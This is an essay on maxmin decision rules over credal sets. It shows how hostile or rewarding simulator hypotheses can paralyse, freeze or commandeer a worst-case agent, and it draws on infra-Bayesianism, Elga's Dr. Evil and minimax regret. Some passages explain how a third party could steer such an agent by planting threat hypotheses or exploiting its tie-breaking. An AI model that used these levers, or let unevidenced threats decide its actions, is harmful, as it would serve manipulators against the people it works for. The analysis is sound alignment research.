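# How hypotheses about hostile or rewarding simulators affect worst-case decision rules

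## Credal sets, the maxmin rule and simulator hypotheses

In standard Bayesian decision theory, an agent that does not know what its acts will lead to gives each way the world might be a single probability. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the act's average utility weighted by those probabilities. An agent with no good grounds for any particular probability can instead keep a set of probability distributions and judge each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Economists call this maxmin expected utility and some statisticians call it Gamma-maximin; "the maxmin rule" is short for both.

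A rule that ranks acts only by their lowest value is very sensitive to what the set contains. The problem is worst with hypotheses in which someone runs the agent's world as a simulation and punishes or rewards the agent's acts. Observation can hardly rule out such hypotheses, and they can attach any consequence to any act. If the set contains a few of them, the maxmin rule may rank all acts equally, forbid every useful act, or make the choice depend on one arbitrary threat. Proposed remedies include weighting the hypotheses, bounding the utilities, learning from experience and excluding some hypotheses.

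### The set and the rule

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents an agent's uncertainty. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so that there is a lowest value to find. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who has built a theory of learning on such sets, gave a simple example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In her example, only two things can happen, so a distribution is one number between 0 and 1, and a credal set is an interval of such numbers, say from 0.3 to 0.45.

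Write C for the credal set, u(a) for the utility that act a brings, and E_P for the average under a distribution P. The maxmin rule picks the act that attains

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{P \in C}\ E_P[u(a)]$$

For each act, the agent calculates the expected utility under the distribution in C that is worst for that act. It then chooses the act with the highest such value. The worst distribution can differ from one act to the next.

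Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, credits the credal set to the philosopher Isaac Levi, the idea of a lowest expected utility to the statistician Peter Walley, and the maxmin rule to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who published their version in 1989. Levi did not recommend maxmin. His rule permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set, and an example from Troffaes shows how the two rules can disagree. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent may take one of six gambles. One pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its lowest expected value is 2.28, when heads has probability 0.28. Another pays 2.35 whichever way the coin falls. Maxmin selects the gamble that always pays 2.35, but Levi's rule excludes it because it is not the best of the six at any probability in the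 interval.

Requiring a credal set to be convex does not affect the maxmin rule, because adding every mixture of the distributions in a set (taking its convex hull) leaves each act's minimum expected utility unchanged. Expected utility is linear in the distribution, so an act's expected utility under a half-and-half mixture of P and Q is the average of its values under P and Q, which is never below the smaller value. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives this as the reason for working with closed convex sets. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) uses the same linearity to pass from a list of possible market shocks to all probability distributions over those shocks without changing the maxmin problem. Adding mixtures of a hostile hypothesis and an ordinary one therefore does not weaken the hostile hypothesis's effect on the minimum, because the hostile hypothesis itself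 remains in the set.

Adding distributions to a credal set can lower an act's minimum expected utility or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, because the original distributions are still in the set. For this reason, economists treat the set's size as a measure of caution. Hill (2018) reports in *Decision under Uncertainty* that, of two agents with the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when its set contains the other's. Enlarging the set can also change how acts rank, because a new distribution may lower one act's minimum but not another's.

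*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the maxmin rule as treating every distribution in the credal set C equally and excluding all others. An outlandish hypothesis therefore counts in full or not at all, depending on whether the decision-maker includes it in C.

### Why anyone uses the rule

The usual motivation comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. In Kosoy's version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if the agent names the colour of the ball drawn. People tend to value bets on red and black equally within each urn but pay less for either bet on the second urn, a pattern economists call ambiguity aversion. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn accounts for this, because the agent's prices for the two bets on that urn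 would have to add up to $100, as they do for the first urn. Suppose instead that the agent's set contains probabilities of red in the second urn ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst-case probability of winning is then 0.3 for either colour, so each bet is worth $30, compared with $50 for a bet on the first urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the maxmin rule follows from a short list of conditions on preferences. An agent who meets them behaves as if it had a utility function and a closed convex set of distributions, and ranked acts by their minimum expected utility over that set. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) restates the conditions. The rule's caution comes from the one it labels uncertainty aversion, which requires that an agent who is indifferent between two acts like a mixture of them at least as well as either. Mixing is attractive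 with the second urn because an agent who tosses a fair coin to decide between red and black wins with probability one half, whatever the urn holds. The mixed bet is therefore worth $50, while each pure bet was worth $30.

Strictly, the agent knows nothing about the second urn, so its set should perhaps run from 0 to 1. Hill points out that the maxmin rule then ranks a bet on black from that urn below a bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, which looks too cautious. A defender can reply that the set represents what the agent believes, which may be narrower than what its information strictly permits. But on Hill's account, we then can't tell from the model whether the agent narrowed the set because it has further beliefs or because it minds uncertainty less. The same doubt arises for anyone who wants to drop a hostile simulator from the set. They may think the hypothesis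 is false, or they may just be unwilling to give up anything to guard against it.

Kosoy bases her own argument for the rule on the difficulty of modelling a complex world, rather than on a distaste for unknown urns. Most theorems about learning agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. She thinks this assumption is hopeless for the real world, which is far more complex than any model an agent can hold and may contain other agents that are modelling the agent itself. A credal set lets the agent describe the world in part. Suppose that every second bit in an endless sequence is zero and the other bits follow no rule the agent could compute. The credal set of all distributions that put a zero in every second place leaves the other bits entirely open. A Bayesian who averaged over the set would have a single distribution, and so would make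 definite predictions about bits it knows nothing about.

In infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, each hypothesis is a credal set of this kind, and the agent holds a prior over such sets. Kosoy told AXRP that if the real world lies inside one of these sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. When the true distribution is in C, the true expected utility of an act cannot be below its minimum over C. An agent that has learned C can therefore count on at least the maxmin value of C in the long run, even if it never learns which member of C is the true one, whereas best-case reasoning gives no such lower bound.

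The guarantee holds only for classes of hypotheses that an agent can learn. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls an act with irrevocable consequences a "trap". If one act leads to lasting success in one environment and lasting failure in another, and a second act does the reverse, no policy does well in both environments. According to the essay, neither the classical theory nor Kosoy's has a good account of what to do in that case. A single act that led a simulator to ruin the agent permanently would be a trap.

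*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a betting game in which the maxmin rule works well. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each of which has the answer yes with probability one half. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of whether his answer is right, so he expects to gain five cents from each bet and accepts. But Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can pick a question he gets wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid's credal set leaves open how Omega chooses. Whatever answers she might give, betting has a negative expected value under some distribution in the set, while declining yields zero under all of them, so she declines.

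One can dispute how much this proves. Bob loses because he is sure that Omega's choice is innocent, and a Bayesian with some suspicion of Omega would also decline. Nate Soares, a critic of the maxmin rule, argues similarly in the essay *Knightian uncertainty*. He says that an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility becomes defensive as it learns that an opponent is working against it, whereas a maxmin agent remains defensive even when nobody is. Soares has in mind an agent with one fixed credal set, so his objection applies less to an agent that can learn which of several credal sets holds.

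### A worst expectation is not a worst outcome

Soares's Game of Drawers shows that the maxmin rule is not a rule against big risks. In the game, an agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (expectation $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (expectation $5) | gain $10 |

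Suppose that utility is proportional to money, that the agent is sure of the odds inside the drawers, and that its credal set allows any probability for each box. The lowest expectation is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the maxmin rule selects drawer A. The agent then loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, although it could have had a guaranteed gain. A Bayesian would make the same choice only if it gave Box 1 a probability above five sixths.

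The formula takes the minimum over distributions, and under each distribution the agent averages over outcomes in the ordinary way. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about which distribution in the credal set is correct, and treats the remaining risk as a Bayesian would. An agent who wanted protection from the bad outcome itself would need a credal set that also varies the odds inside the drawers. Troffaes notes that when the set contains every distribution, the rule becomes plain maximin, which ranks acts by their worst possible outcome. Drawer B ranks highest under maximin because its worst outcome is a gain of $2.

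But an agent that reasons this way has no obvious place to stop. If the odds inside the drawers may be wrong, the promise to pay may be worthless too. Soares contrasts the everyday worst case, losing the bet, with the one a thorough reasoner has to consider: "the bet was a lie and now everybody will be tortured forever." He concludes that nobody can maximise the real worst case in a system of any complexity, and that the maxmin rule stays usable only because its users confine it to some part of their uncertainty, a choice he regards as arbitrary. Kosoy would presumably answer that the set should cover what the agent cannot hope to learn. That criterion is principled, but it is not obvious that it excludes hostile simulators.

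In another of Soares's examples, a tennis match is already over, and the agent's set allows the probability that Anabel won to be 0 or 1. According to Soares, a maxmin agent would turn down a bet at a billion to one on the player of its choice, because for either player the set contains a distribution on which that player has certainly lost. This is right if the agent must name a player itself. If it may let a coin toss choose the player, it wins with probability one half under every distribution in the set, which makes the bet very favourable. Kosoy points out more generally that a randomised choice can beat every definite one with credal sets, but not with a single distribution. Tossing a coin does not help against an opponent who can foresee how it lands.

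### Simulator hypotheses

People who work with the maxmin rule often talk as if there were an adversary. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* calls whatever force picks the worst environment in the set "Murphy". In Kosoy's thesis, the formula has the structure of a game against an enemy, but the enemy represents only the agent's caution about what it cannot quantify. Under a simulator hypothesis, someone with the power to pick the worst environment really exists.

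A simulator hypothesis is a hypothesis that someone runs the agent's world and can punish or reward the agent's acts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea that human beings live in a computer simulation its present form in 2003. He argued that an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors a great many times. So either civilisations like ours die out before they reach that stage, or those that reach it do not run many such simulations, or we are probably in one. Bostrom added that everyone would then have to consider simulators who might reward or punish what people do, possibly by moral standards. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2023) takes up this remark in a discussion of the risks of simulated life.

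Bostrom's argument does not imply anything about what the simulators would reward. Katsamakas discusses reasons for building a simulated universe, including teaching, entertainment, historical research and museum exhibits. A historian and a games company would presumably want quite different things from the people inside. The simulator hypotheses therefore form a very large family, with one for each combination of a trigger (an act or event that might set off the punishment or reward) and a size of punishment or reward. Many of them are mimics, meaning that they predict exactly the same observations as the ordinary hypothesis until the trigger occurs.

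A permissive credal set will contain simulator hypotheses, more or less by construction. The agent keeps a set to avoid excluding hypotheses it has no grounds to exclude, and a simulator hypothesis that matches the ordinary one until some trigger occurs fits the evidence equally well until then. Designers also have reasons to want a broad set. A reply in the discussion under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that people build learning systems because they do not know much of what the system will need to know, so the class of hypotheses must be extremely broad and mostly uninformative. A set that broad need not mention simulators. If it leaves the result of some act open all the way down to ruin, it already contains a distribution on which the act brings ruin, and a punishing simulator is only one explanation of how that could happen. Simulator hypotheses extend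 the risk of ruin to more acts, because an act that has gone well ten thousand times would seem safe under most other explanations, but not under one in which the simulator has been waiting for the next occasion.

Under the maxmin rule with a fixed set, the probability of a simulator hypothesis makes no difference; all that counts is whether the hypothesis is in the set. Katsamakas cites work that estimates the chance of living in a simulation at a little under one half, as well as authors who reject the whole argument. Who is right would matter a great deal to a Bayesian.

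Troffaes, like most writers on the subject, assumes that the uncertain state of the world does not depend on what the agent decides. A simulator who reacts to the agent seems to violate this assumption. The usual solution is to treat the simulator's policy as the state. The hypothesis "whoever runs the world punishes work", for example, is true or false whatever the agent does, and only the utility depends on both the act and the policy. Each act then has one expected utility under each hypothesis, and the formula applies as before.

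### Three acts and six hypotheses

In this example, an agent must choose one of three acts and cannot randomize between them. Work is useful and normally goes well. Wait is safe but achieves little. Obey means following an odd demand, such as copying out the same meaningless string of digits every morning, which in an ordinary world wastes most of the agent's time. Utility 0 stands for ruin, and no hypothesis in the example assigns any act less than that. Each entry is an expected utility, so it already averages over the ordinary luck involved in the act.

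| Hypothesis | Work | Wait | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: the ordinary world | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D: ruin, whatever the agent does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W: a simulator punishes Work | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| O: a simulator punishes everything except Obey | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A: a simulator punishes Obey | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R: a simulator rewards Obey with r | 0.9 | 0.5 | r |

W, O, A and R agree with N except where the simulator steps in. D has no trigger, since nothing the agent does or avoids makes any difference. A credal set for this agent consists of some of the six rows and all their mixtures. Because adding mixtures never changes a column's minimum, the maxmin rule values each act at the lowest entry in its column among the rows in the set. The size of the reward r is left open, and the agent's ordinary experience, where obeying brings 0.2, gives no evidence of how large it might be.

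## How one hostile hypothesis decides the worst case

If the agent's credal set contained only N, the ordinary hypothesis, the maxmin rule would select Work, with a lowest expected utility of 0.9. Adding a second hypothesis can overturn that choice even if that hypothesis contains no information about which act is better, because the minimum depends on how bad outcomes are overall under each hypothesis as well as on how the acts compare under it.

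### An added constant

Consider first an agent that gives each hypothesis a weight and ranks acts by their weighted average, as a Bayesian does. Write U_i(a) for the expected utility of act a under hypothesis i, and p_i for the weight of i. Now pick one hypothesis, k, and add the same amount c to the utility of every act under it. The average for act a becomes

$$\sum_i p_i U_i(a) + p_k c$$

The extra term is the same for every act, so it doesn't change their ranking. A Bayesian who suspects that a simulator will take half a unit of utility from everyone, whatever they do, expects less utility but has no reason to act differently.

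Under the maxmin rule, the same change gives act a the value

$$\min\left\{U_k(a)+c,\ \min_{i\neq k} U_i(a)\right\}$$

Here c affects an act's minimum only if k is the worst hypothesis for that act, so it can change the minimums of some acts and not others. In the set {N, W}, where W is the hypothesis that a simulator punishes Work, Work has a minimum of 0 and Wait a minimum of 0.5, so the agent waits. If c is added to all three entries in row W, Work's minimum rises with c, but Wait's stays at 0.5 because Wait is also worth 0.5 under N. Once c is above 0.5, the agent works, even though the simulator still punishes Work as harshly relative to Wait as it did before.

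The same thing happens without simulators. Someone choosing between two restaurants might include in their credal set a distribution on which their house burns down that evening. The fire has nothing to do with the restaurants, but it is the worst case for both. The maxmin rule therefore compares the restaurants only on the assumption that the house burns down, and it may choose the one nearer home just because it is nearer.

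The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing under ignorance by the conditions they satisfy. One of his conditions is that adding a constant to every act's utility in a single state of the world should not change the choice. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this "bonus invariance" and note that the maxmin rule violates it. (Adding the same constant in every state is harmless, since all the minimums then move together.)

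Bonus invariance is hard to object to, but the only rule that satisfies it along with three other conditions is the one that gives every state equal probability. The other conditions are that the rule ranks acts consistently, never selects an act that is worse than another in every state, and ignores the names of the states. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin 1979) restates this theorem, which is due to Milnor.

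If an agent gives every state equal probability, its choice can depend on how the states are divided. Suppose it gives equal weight to N and to O, the hypothesis that a simulator punishes everything except Obey. Work then averages 0.45 and Obey 0.2, so the agent works. If someone splits O into four variants that differ only in the simulator's name, N and the four variants each get a weight of one fifth. Work's average drops to 0.18 while Obey's stays at 0.2, so the agent obeys.

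The maxmin rule is immune to this trick, because copying a row never changes a minimum. Maskin thinks this immunity captures complete ignorance better than any other condition. By Milnor's theorem, no rule that meets the other requirements can have both this immunity and bonus invariance. An agent that weights hypotheses unequally can keep bonus invariance without letting the number of hypotheses decide its choice, but it is then no longer claiming complete ignorance.

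### Four credal sets from one table

Adding a constant to a hypothesis's utilities distorts the worst-case ranking most when the agent's choice makes no difference under that hypothesis. If every act has the same utility c under some hypothesis, each act's minimum is the smaller of c and its minimum over the rest of the set. Suppose the only other hypothesis is N. With c at 0.6, the minimums are 0.6 for Work, 0.5 for Wait and 0.2 for Obey, so the ranking doesn't change. With c at 0.3, Work and Wait tie at 0.3 and only Obey is below them. With c at 0, as in hypothesis D, all three tie. Such a hypothesis can make two acts tie but can't reverse their order, and as c falls, the best acts tie first.

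The table below gives each act's minimum for {N, D} and for three sets in which a simulator reacts to what the agent does. A is the hypothesis that a simulator punishes Obey.

| Credal set | Work | Wait | Obey | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {N, D} | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie |
| {N, W} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Wait |
| {N, O} | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Obey |
| {N, O, A} | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie |

In {N, W}, the agent gives up 0.4 in the ordinary world to avoid a punishment that may never come. The philosopher Preston Greene discusses a hypothesis with this structure, that the people running our universe might shut it down if we developed simulation technology or ran experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation. If that hypothesis is in the credal set and abstaining is at all better than ruin, the maxmin rule forbids both activities, however much anyone would learn from them.

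With the hypotheses {N, O}, the worst-case rule has the agent spend its mornings copying out digits. The worst case for Obey is better by 0.2, but any positive margin would lead to the same choice. If copying took up so much of the day that the value of Obey fell to 0.001 under both hypotheses, the agent would still copy. A Bayesian with these two hypotheses and the original utilities would obey only if O had a probability above 7/9.

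Adding A to that set removes the reason to obey, because Obey now also has a 0 in its column. It does not restore the reason to work, because Work still has its 0 from O, and adding more hypotheses cannot remove it.

All four results follow from the fact that 0 is the lowest utility in the table. If any row in the set has a 0 in an act's column, that act's minimum is 0. The maxmin rule therefore rules out every act that some hypothesis connects with ruin, however good the act is in the ordinary world. From the acts that nobody has thought of a threat against, it selects the one with the highest minimum. If there are no such acts, all acts tie.

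These results are different failures, though people may call any of them paralysis. With {N, W} the agent is too cautious, because the rule ranks Wait strictly first. With {N, O} it is obedient and not paralysed, since it acts every morning. With the two tied sets it is indifferent, and the rule gives it no guidance. An observer could easily confuse indifference with caution, because an agent whose designers made inaction the default will wait in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to make waiting less attractive. If Wait's value fell to 0.1 under every hypothesis that now gives it 0.5, the agent with {N, W} would switch to Obey, worth 0.2, while the agent with {N, D} would go on waiting.

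### When every act ties

When all acts tie, the maxmin rule permits every one of them, including very bad ones. Suppose the agent also had an act called Wreck, which causes ruin even in the ordinary world. Its minimum is 0, the same as Work's minimum in {N, D}, so the rule permits it too. For anyone who adopted the rule for safety, an agent that may choose Wreck is probably worse than one that refuses to do anything.

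An agent that has to act will still do something, and some detail of its construction will determine what it does. It may take the first act on its list or continue what it was doing. The tie in {N, D} holds only if ruin is exactly as bad after each act, so a tiny difference can decide the choice. Suppose that under D the simulator made the end slightly less unpleasant for an agent that copied, so that Obey was worth 0.001 there instead of 0. The maxmin rule would then select Obey, even though doing so loses 0.7 in the ordinary world.

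An obvious fix is to break ties by weak dominance. One act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good under every hypothesis in the set and better under at least one. Maskin lists never choosing a dominated act as the usual admissibility condition. This condition cannot conflict with the maxmin rule here, because an act's minimum is at least as high as that of any act it dominates. In {N, D}, Work does better than the other acts in the ordinary world and equally badly under D, so the agent works. The tie-break also rules out Wreck.

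In {N, O, A}, weak dominance does only part of the job:

| Hypothesis | Work | Wait | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Work dominates Wait, since it is better under N and A and equal under O. Neither Work nor Obey dominates the other, because Work is better under N and A while Obey is better under O. Dominance therefore rules out Wait but cannot decide between Work and Obey. If W joins the set, Wait is better than Work under one hypothesis, so it is no longer dominated and the agent must again consider all three acts. Dominance settles a choice only when the losing act is not better under any hypothesis, and a permissive set will usually contain a simulator who favours that act.

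Maskin also studies a more elaborate tie-breaker, the lexicographic maximin rule. If two acts tie at their lowest value, the agent compares their second-lowest values, then their third-lowest, and so on until two values differ. This rule satisfies a condition Maskin introduced, that adding a state in which all acts have the same value should not change the choice. The ordinary maxmin rule fails that condition, as the choice from {N, D} shows.

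The lexicographic rule's result depends on how many times each hypothesis is listed. In {N, O, A}, Work's values in ascending order are 0, 0.9 and 0.9, while Obey's are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the agent works, as desired. If O is listed twice, Work's values are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9, while Obey's are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the agent obeys. The lexicographic rule therefore lacks the immunity to copying that made the maxmin rule attractive. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to a credal set, which contains every mixture of its members, because an act's expected utilities then normally form a continuous range, which has a lowest value but no second-lowest.

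### Who gains from a threat

These calculations hold even if no simulator exists. The agent with hypothesis set {N, O} obeys because the set includes O, and someone may have stood to benefit from putting O there.

Suppose the digits are actually instructions to a bank, and the person who wrote them makes money each time the agent copies them out. To get a Bayesian with the utilities in the table to copy them, this person would need evidence that makes O seem very probable. With a maxmin agent, they only need to get O into the set, and if the set is permissive, describing O may be enough. They then have an incentive to make sure nobody describes A.

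The threat can come from a real institution with a real laboratory. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message that it has built a duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, whose experiences are indistinguishable from his own. The duplicate is reading the same message, and the Force will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or Dr. Evil. If he cares more about avoiding torture than about his plans, he should surrender.

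Elga's conclusion depends on a principle of indifference, and Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. If Dr. Evil has no idea whether he is the original or the duplicate, that ignorance does not amount to a probability of one half. Similar reasoning leads people to credal sets. But the objection would not help Dr. Evil if he followed the maxmin rule. If he replaced the probability of one half with a range around it, he would judge defiance by the highest probability that he is the duplicate, and his reason to surrender would presumably get stronger.

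*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post, compares Dr. Evil's position with a similar threat aimed at an AI. The blogger doubts that Elga would let himself be deterred in Dr. Evil's place, but admits that nobody could test this. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that an AI that believed simulators would switch it off for misbehaving would have an incentive to serve what it took to be their goals. Neither plan needs a maxmin agent, though a maxmin agent would be much easier to deter.

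### Opposite threats

The natural reply is that the person with the bank instructions can't keep A out of the set for long. Anyone who can describe a simulator who punishes the agent for not copying can also describe one who punishes it for copying, and the evidence fits both. An agent that treats hypotheses even-handedly will think of the second as soon as it hears of the first, so every threat with no evidence behind it would be cancelled by an opposite threat.

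A Bayesian can reasonably hope that opposite threats of similar weight will offset each other, leaving the ordinary benefits of the acts to decide. But keeping the weights similar may take some work. Elga notes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and due for torture if it surrendered. On getting the message, he would be confident that he was one of those brains and would refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

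If Dr. Evil followed the maxmin rule and treated each possibility as a separate hypothesis in his credal set, the race would end in a tie after one brain on each side, because adding more brains would not change the minimum. Opposite threats do not offset each other under this rule. Each threat lowers the worst-case value of the acts it targets, and the second does not undo the effect of the first. With {N, O, A}, the rule no longer requires the agent to obey, but it leaves the agent indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

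That is a setback for the person with the bank instructions, but a competitor who only wanted the agent to stop working may be content with any result in which Work is no longer the clear choice. Somebody who knows how the agent breaks ties can still steer it. For example, if the agent prefers the most recent suggestion whenever acts are tied, the person with the bank instructions can add both threats themselves and then suggest copying.

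The tie also depends on assuming that the agent cannot randomise. If it could, it would do better to work with probability 2/11 and obey with probability 9/11. Its expected utility would then be about 0.16 under both O and A and 0.33 under N, raising the lowest value from 0 to 0.16. Randomising would help only a little, because the agent would still spend nine mornings out of eleven copying digits. Adding a hypothesis in which a simulator ruins any agent that randomises would restore the tie.

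Threats may not actually come in pairs. The maxmin rule makes pairing easier in one respect, because A need not be as plausible as O. But most agents would have to exclude hypotheses that are too far-fetched or too complicated to state. If an agent's cutoff just includes O and just excludes A, the agent obeys completely, although it regards the two as almost equally credible.

The threats must also be equally severe, as they are in the table, where both end in ruin at utility 0. Suppose instead that the simulator in O would bring Work and Wait down to −11, and the simulator in A would bring Obey down to −10. Obey would then have the highest minimum, so the agent would copy the digits. Elga's race would start again, with each side trying to describe a worse punishment than the other.

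### Precommitting against blackmail

An agent might instead resolve in advance not to give in. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes a field she calls metacosmology, which would study which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the minds in those universes would want, and what resources they would have. The result would be a distribution over specific simulation hypotheses. She warns that this knowledge could be dangerous, because people who knew which simulators were likely and what they wanted would be open to blackmail by them, and would need to precommit to refusing it.

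Elsewhere in the same notes, in a discussion of how an advanced AI project should treat outsiders, Kosoy defines a threat as an attempt to shape someone's incentives in a way they would be better off precommitting to resist. This definition shows why a precommitment can work. Suppose a simulator wants the digits copied, can see how the agent makes decisions, and is somewhat worse off when it carries out a punishment. If the agent would give in, a threat benefits the simulator, and the agent ends up with 0.2. If the agent would work no matter what, a threat would only leave the simulator worse off, so it makes none, and the agent gets 0.9, as in the ordinary world.

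We can call this hypothesis B. B looks exactly like O to an agent that decides only after the threat is in place, with 0 for Work and 0.2 for Obey. An agent that chooses its policy beforehand sees B as like N. If that agent used maxmin with the set {N, B}, it would commit to working, for a minimum of 0.9.

In O as it stands in the table, however, the simulator punishes everything except Obey, whatever policy the agent has adopted and whether or not the punishment achieves anything. An agent that precommitted to working would be ruined. O is not a threat by Kosoy's definition, because the agent would not be better off precommitting to ignore it. It is closer to a natural hazard, though a person is behind it. A simulator might behave this way out of moral conviction or curiosity, or as an experiment. Greene's simulators, if they exist, might have their own reasons for ending universes that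 develop simulation technology, without trying to influence anyone inside.

Another problem is who commits first. A simulator that wanted the digits copied might commit to punishing every refusal before it looked at the agent's policy, hoping that agents would give in. Whether this works depends on how agents generally respond, and either side could plausibly hold out longer. A simulator that has already made this commitment affects the agent's decision in the same way as O.

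An agent using the maxmin rule will not make the precommitment to work while O remains in the set. Committing to work has a minimum of 0 in {N, B, O} and committing to obey has a minimum of 0.2, so the agent chooses to obey. The agent also can't easily tell B from O by experience, since both may be mimics. To keep B and drop O, it would need some other reason to think that simulators who punish do so to get something.

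## When a promised reward changes the choice, and how other rules respond

Promising a reward usually doesn't make a maxmin agent obey. Suppose hypothesis R is the same as N, the ordinary world, except that a simulator rewards Obey with utility r. With the credal set {N, R}, Work has a minimum of 0.9 and Wait a minimum of 0.5, the same as without R. Obey is worth r under R but 0.2 under N, so its minimum is 0.2 for every r above 0.2. The agent therefore chooses Work however large the reward is.

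More generally, adding a hypothesis doesn't change any act's minimum if every act does at least as well under the new hypothesis as its current minimum. When N is in the set, this condition always holds for a hypothesis in which a simulator only adds good things to the ordinary world.

### When the reward counts

This result depends on the set containing N itself, the distribution that gives R no probability at all. Suppose instead that every distribution in the set gives R a probability of at least d, perhaps because the agent has some evidence of the simulator and can't defend a lower figure. The worst distribution for Obey then gives R exactly d, and Obey's minimum is

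$$0.2(1-d)+rd = 0.2+d(r-0.2)$$

Work is still worth 0.9, so Obey wins once

$$d>\frac{0.7}{r-0.2}$$

For r = 5 the threshold is about 0.146, and for r = 100 it is about 0.007. If utility has no upper bound, then for any positive d, some reward is large enough to make the agent obey.

A Bayesian who gave R probability d would switch at the same point. In this example, a maxmin agent responds to a promise like a Bayesian who gives it the lowest probability in the set, and to a threat like a Bayesian who gives it the highest. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a simulator between 0.1 and 0.8. With the simulator in O, who punishes everything except Obey, Work's minimum is 0.18 and the agent obeys. With the simulator in R, who offers 5, Obey's minimum is 0.68 and the agent works. A Bayesian at the midpoint, 0.45, would instead defy the threat, because Work would average about 0.5, and accept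 the promise, because Obey would average about 2.4.

### A reward in a bleak world

"Promise" and "threat" describe how R and O differ from the ordinary world, but the maxmin rule uses only the utilities. Under another possible hypothesis, the world is about to end for reasons unconnected with any simulator, and a simulator will rescue agents who have copied out the digits. Their lives afterwards will be worth 0.2, so Obey is worth 0.2 while Work and Wait are worth 0. These are the same utilities as in row O, so the agent obeys the simulator whether it is offering rescue or making a threat.

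If promises fail, a person who wants the digits copied can describe a worse world instead of a bigger reward. If Work and Wait are both worth less than 0.2 under the new hypothesis, the agent obeys even if the reward raises the value of Obey only to 0.2. If Work is worth 0.3 under that hypothesis and Wait is worth nothing, the agent works even if Obey is worth 1,000. The maxmin rule therefore protects an agent against promised rewards only when the new hypothesis leaves it a tolerable alternative to obeying.

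### Minimax regret

Other rules for choosing with a credal set handle some of these hypotheses better. Minimax regret, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each act with the best act under the same hypothesis. The regret of act a under hypothesis i is

$$\max_b U_i(b)-U_i(a)$$

and the rule selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. These are the regrets for the six hypotheses, with r above 0.9:

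| Hypothesis | Work | Wait | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| O | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| R | r − 0.9 | r − 0.5 | 0 |

Allowing mixtures of the hypotheses makes no difference here either, because an act's regret under a mixture never exceeds its largest regret under the hypotheses in it.

Hypothesis D, on which the agent is ruined whatever it does, doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret, because any hypothesis that gives every act the same utility gives every act zero regret. With {N, O}, the agent chooses Work, because Work's largest regret is 0.2 and Obey's is 0.7. Adding A, on which a simulator punishes Obey, only strengthens the case for Work.

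This protection depends on the payoffs, however. If the simulator in O can push the payoffs of Work and Wait below −0.5, Work's regret under O exceeds 0.7 and the agent obeys. An agent using minimax regret can also be bribed, unlike one using maxmin. With {N, R}, the agent regrets missing the reward if it doesn't obey, so it obeys once r − 0.9 exceeds 0.7, which happens when r exceeds 1.6. The rule also doesn't help against W, the hypothesis that a simulator punishes only Work. With {N, W}, the largest regret is 0.5 for Work and 0.4 for Wait, so the agent waits, as it did under maxmin.

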